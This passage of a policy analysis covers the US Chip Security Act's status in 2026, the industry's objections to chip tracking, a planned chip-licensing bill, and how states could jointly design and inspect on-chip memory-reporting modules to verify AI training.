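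The Chip Security Act might not lead to any change in chip design. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a replacement text proposed that July, would accept regular audits at the customer's site, certificates from a US company that controls the chips, or signals exchanged with a trusted server. It also states that nothing in the act directs the government to require kill switches or location hardware.

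The 2025 Senate version could still lead to a memory-reporting requirement. The Commerce Department would have a year to study further security features, including ways to prevent tampering and "workload verification methods". It could then require the useful ones on exported chips within two more years. On that timetable, a law passed in December 2026 could lead to such a requirement by the end of 2029. But the rule would cover only exports, so it wouldn't help another country check what American companies were training at home.

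The act has come close to becoming law:

- On 26 March 2026, a House committee approved its version by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*.
- By November, the Senate had included the act in its version of the annual defense bill. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had not endorsed it.
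- On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval that the act needed to enter the final defense bill, as Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports from unnamed sources.

As of 4 December 2026, Congress had not released or passed the final bill. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, so the act will probably become law. Eastland describes the requirement as a mechanism for tracking location or monitoring inventory. It is still unclear whether the final text keeps the study of workload verification.

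### The industry's objection and the planned licensing bill

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the act, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had privately said chip tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not confirm Foster's account.

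The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which disputes the industry's case, adds that working prototypes of location checks already exist on H100s. It also objects to the industry's demand for proof at global scale, since nobody can test a system at that scale before deploying it.

The industry's objection would be much stronger against memory reporting than against location checks, which can use keys and software that an H100 already has. Nobody has demonstrated random, signed snapshots of an accelerator's memory. Before requiring them, a government would need to pay for a prototype and let outside experts attack it. CNAS proposed something similar in 2024, including a public prize for finding flaws in the security hardware of existing AI chips.

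Cost is another objection. *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO* (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026) notes that the act could bring NVIDIA new compliance costs. A former congressman fears in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that customers will turn to other suppliers. He compares the act to a 1998 law that put satellites under the same export rules as missiles, after which foreign companies advertised satellites with no American parts. He also says, without a source, that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

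If buyers did switch, the share of new chips with a reporting feature would fall. The risk is probably greater for memory reporting than for location checks, because a customer may not mind revealing which country its chips are in but will care a lot about keeping its model weights secret.

Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), it would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. The Chip Security Act could reveal that a chip had been smuggled but couldn't switch it off. Reuters reported in May 2025 that Foster was already planning a bill to stop unlicensed chips from starting up.

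A licensing law would help memory reporting more than a location law would, even though a licensing law wouldn't require reports. To enforce licences against a chip's owner, chipmakers would need to build something like the CNAS module, with protected keys and firmware that the owner can't replace. They could later add a memory reader to it. But the module would also contain an off-switch, which would make foreign buyers more suspicious.

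### Would another state believe the chip?

China's cybersecurity regulator has already asked NVIDIA about backdoors. The company denies that its GPUs have any, but outsiders can't fully check this while most of the firmware is secret.

CNAS argues that on-chip governance doesn't need secret monitoring or insecure backdoors. A memory reader could avoid both if its design were public and it sent out only hashes. But a Chinese company would still have to trust that a later firmware update wouldn't let the reader send out the company's model weights.

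China would also doubt reports from NVIDIA chips in American data centers, since NVIDIA might have signed firmware that hides forbidden training. The United States would have the same doubts about reports from Huawei chips in China. Better tamper protection wouldn't remove these doubts, because the company that designed the protection could be helping the suspected cheat.

### What joint design and inspection could change

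The two states could agree on one public design for the module and require their chipmakers to use it. Petrie recommends checking the final chip design, then taking apart and imaging a random sample of finished chips. If a factory had altered 1% of its chips, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip. At $30,000 per chip, the sample would cost $9 million. If every chip had a backdoor, inspectors would need to open only one, but they would still have to recognise the backdoor among billions of transistors.

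Designers could make the module easier to inspect by putting it on its own small piece of silicon, made with an older process that produces wires large enough to image clearly. Inspectors could then compare the whole module with the published design. They would still have to examine the part of the main processor that connects the module to the HBM, because a hidden circuit there could feed the module false data.

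Another option would be to put two modules on each chip, one designed by each side. Both would hash the same memory at the same moment, and the verifier would accept the report only if the hashes matched. Neither side could then fake a report through its own module alone. But each side would have to let the other's module read its chips' memory, so the chip would need to restrict both modules to sending out short, fixed-length reports.

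The module could also require several governments to sign any firmware update. Ansari discusses a related proposal, in which several governments would have to approve a large training run before it could start. He found no prototype, and nobody has settled who should hold the keys or what should happen when one government doesn't respond. If a government didn't respond to a memory-reporting firmware update, the chips could keep running the last approved version.
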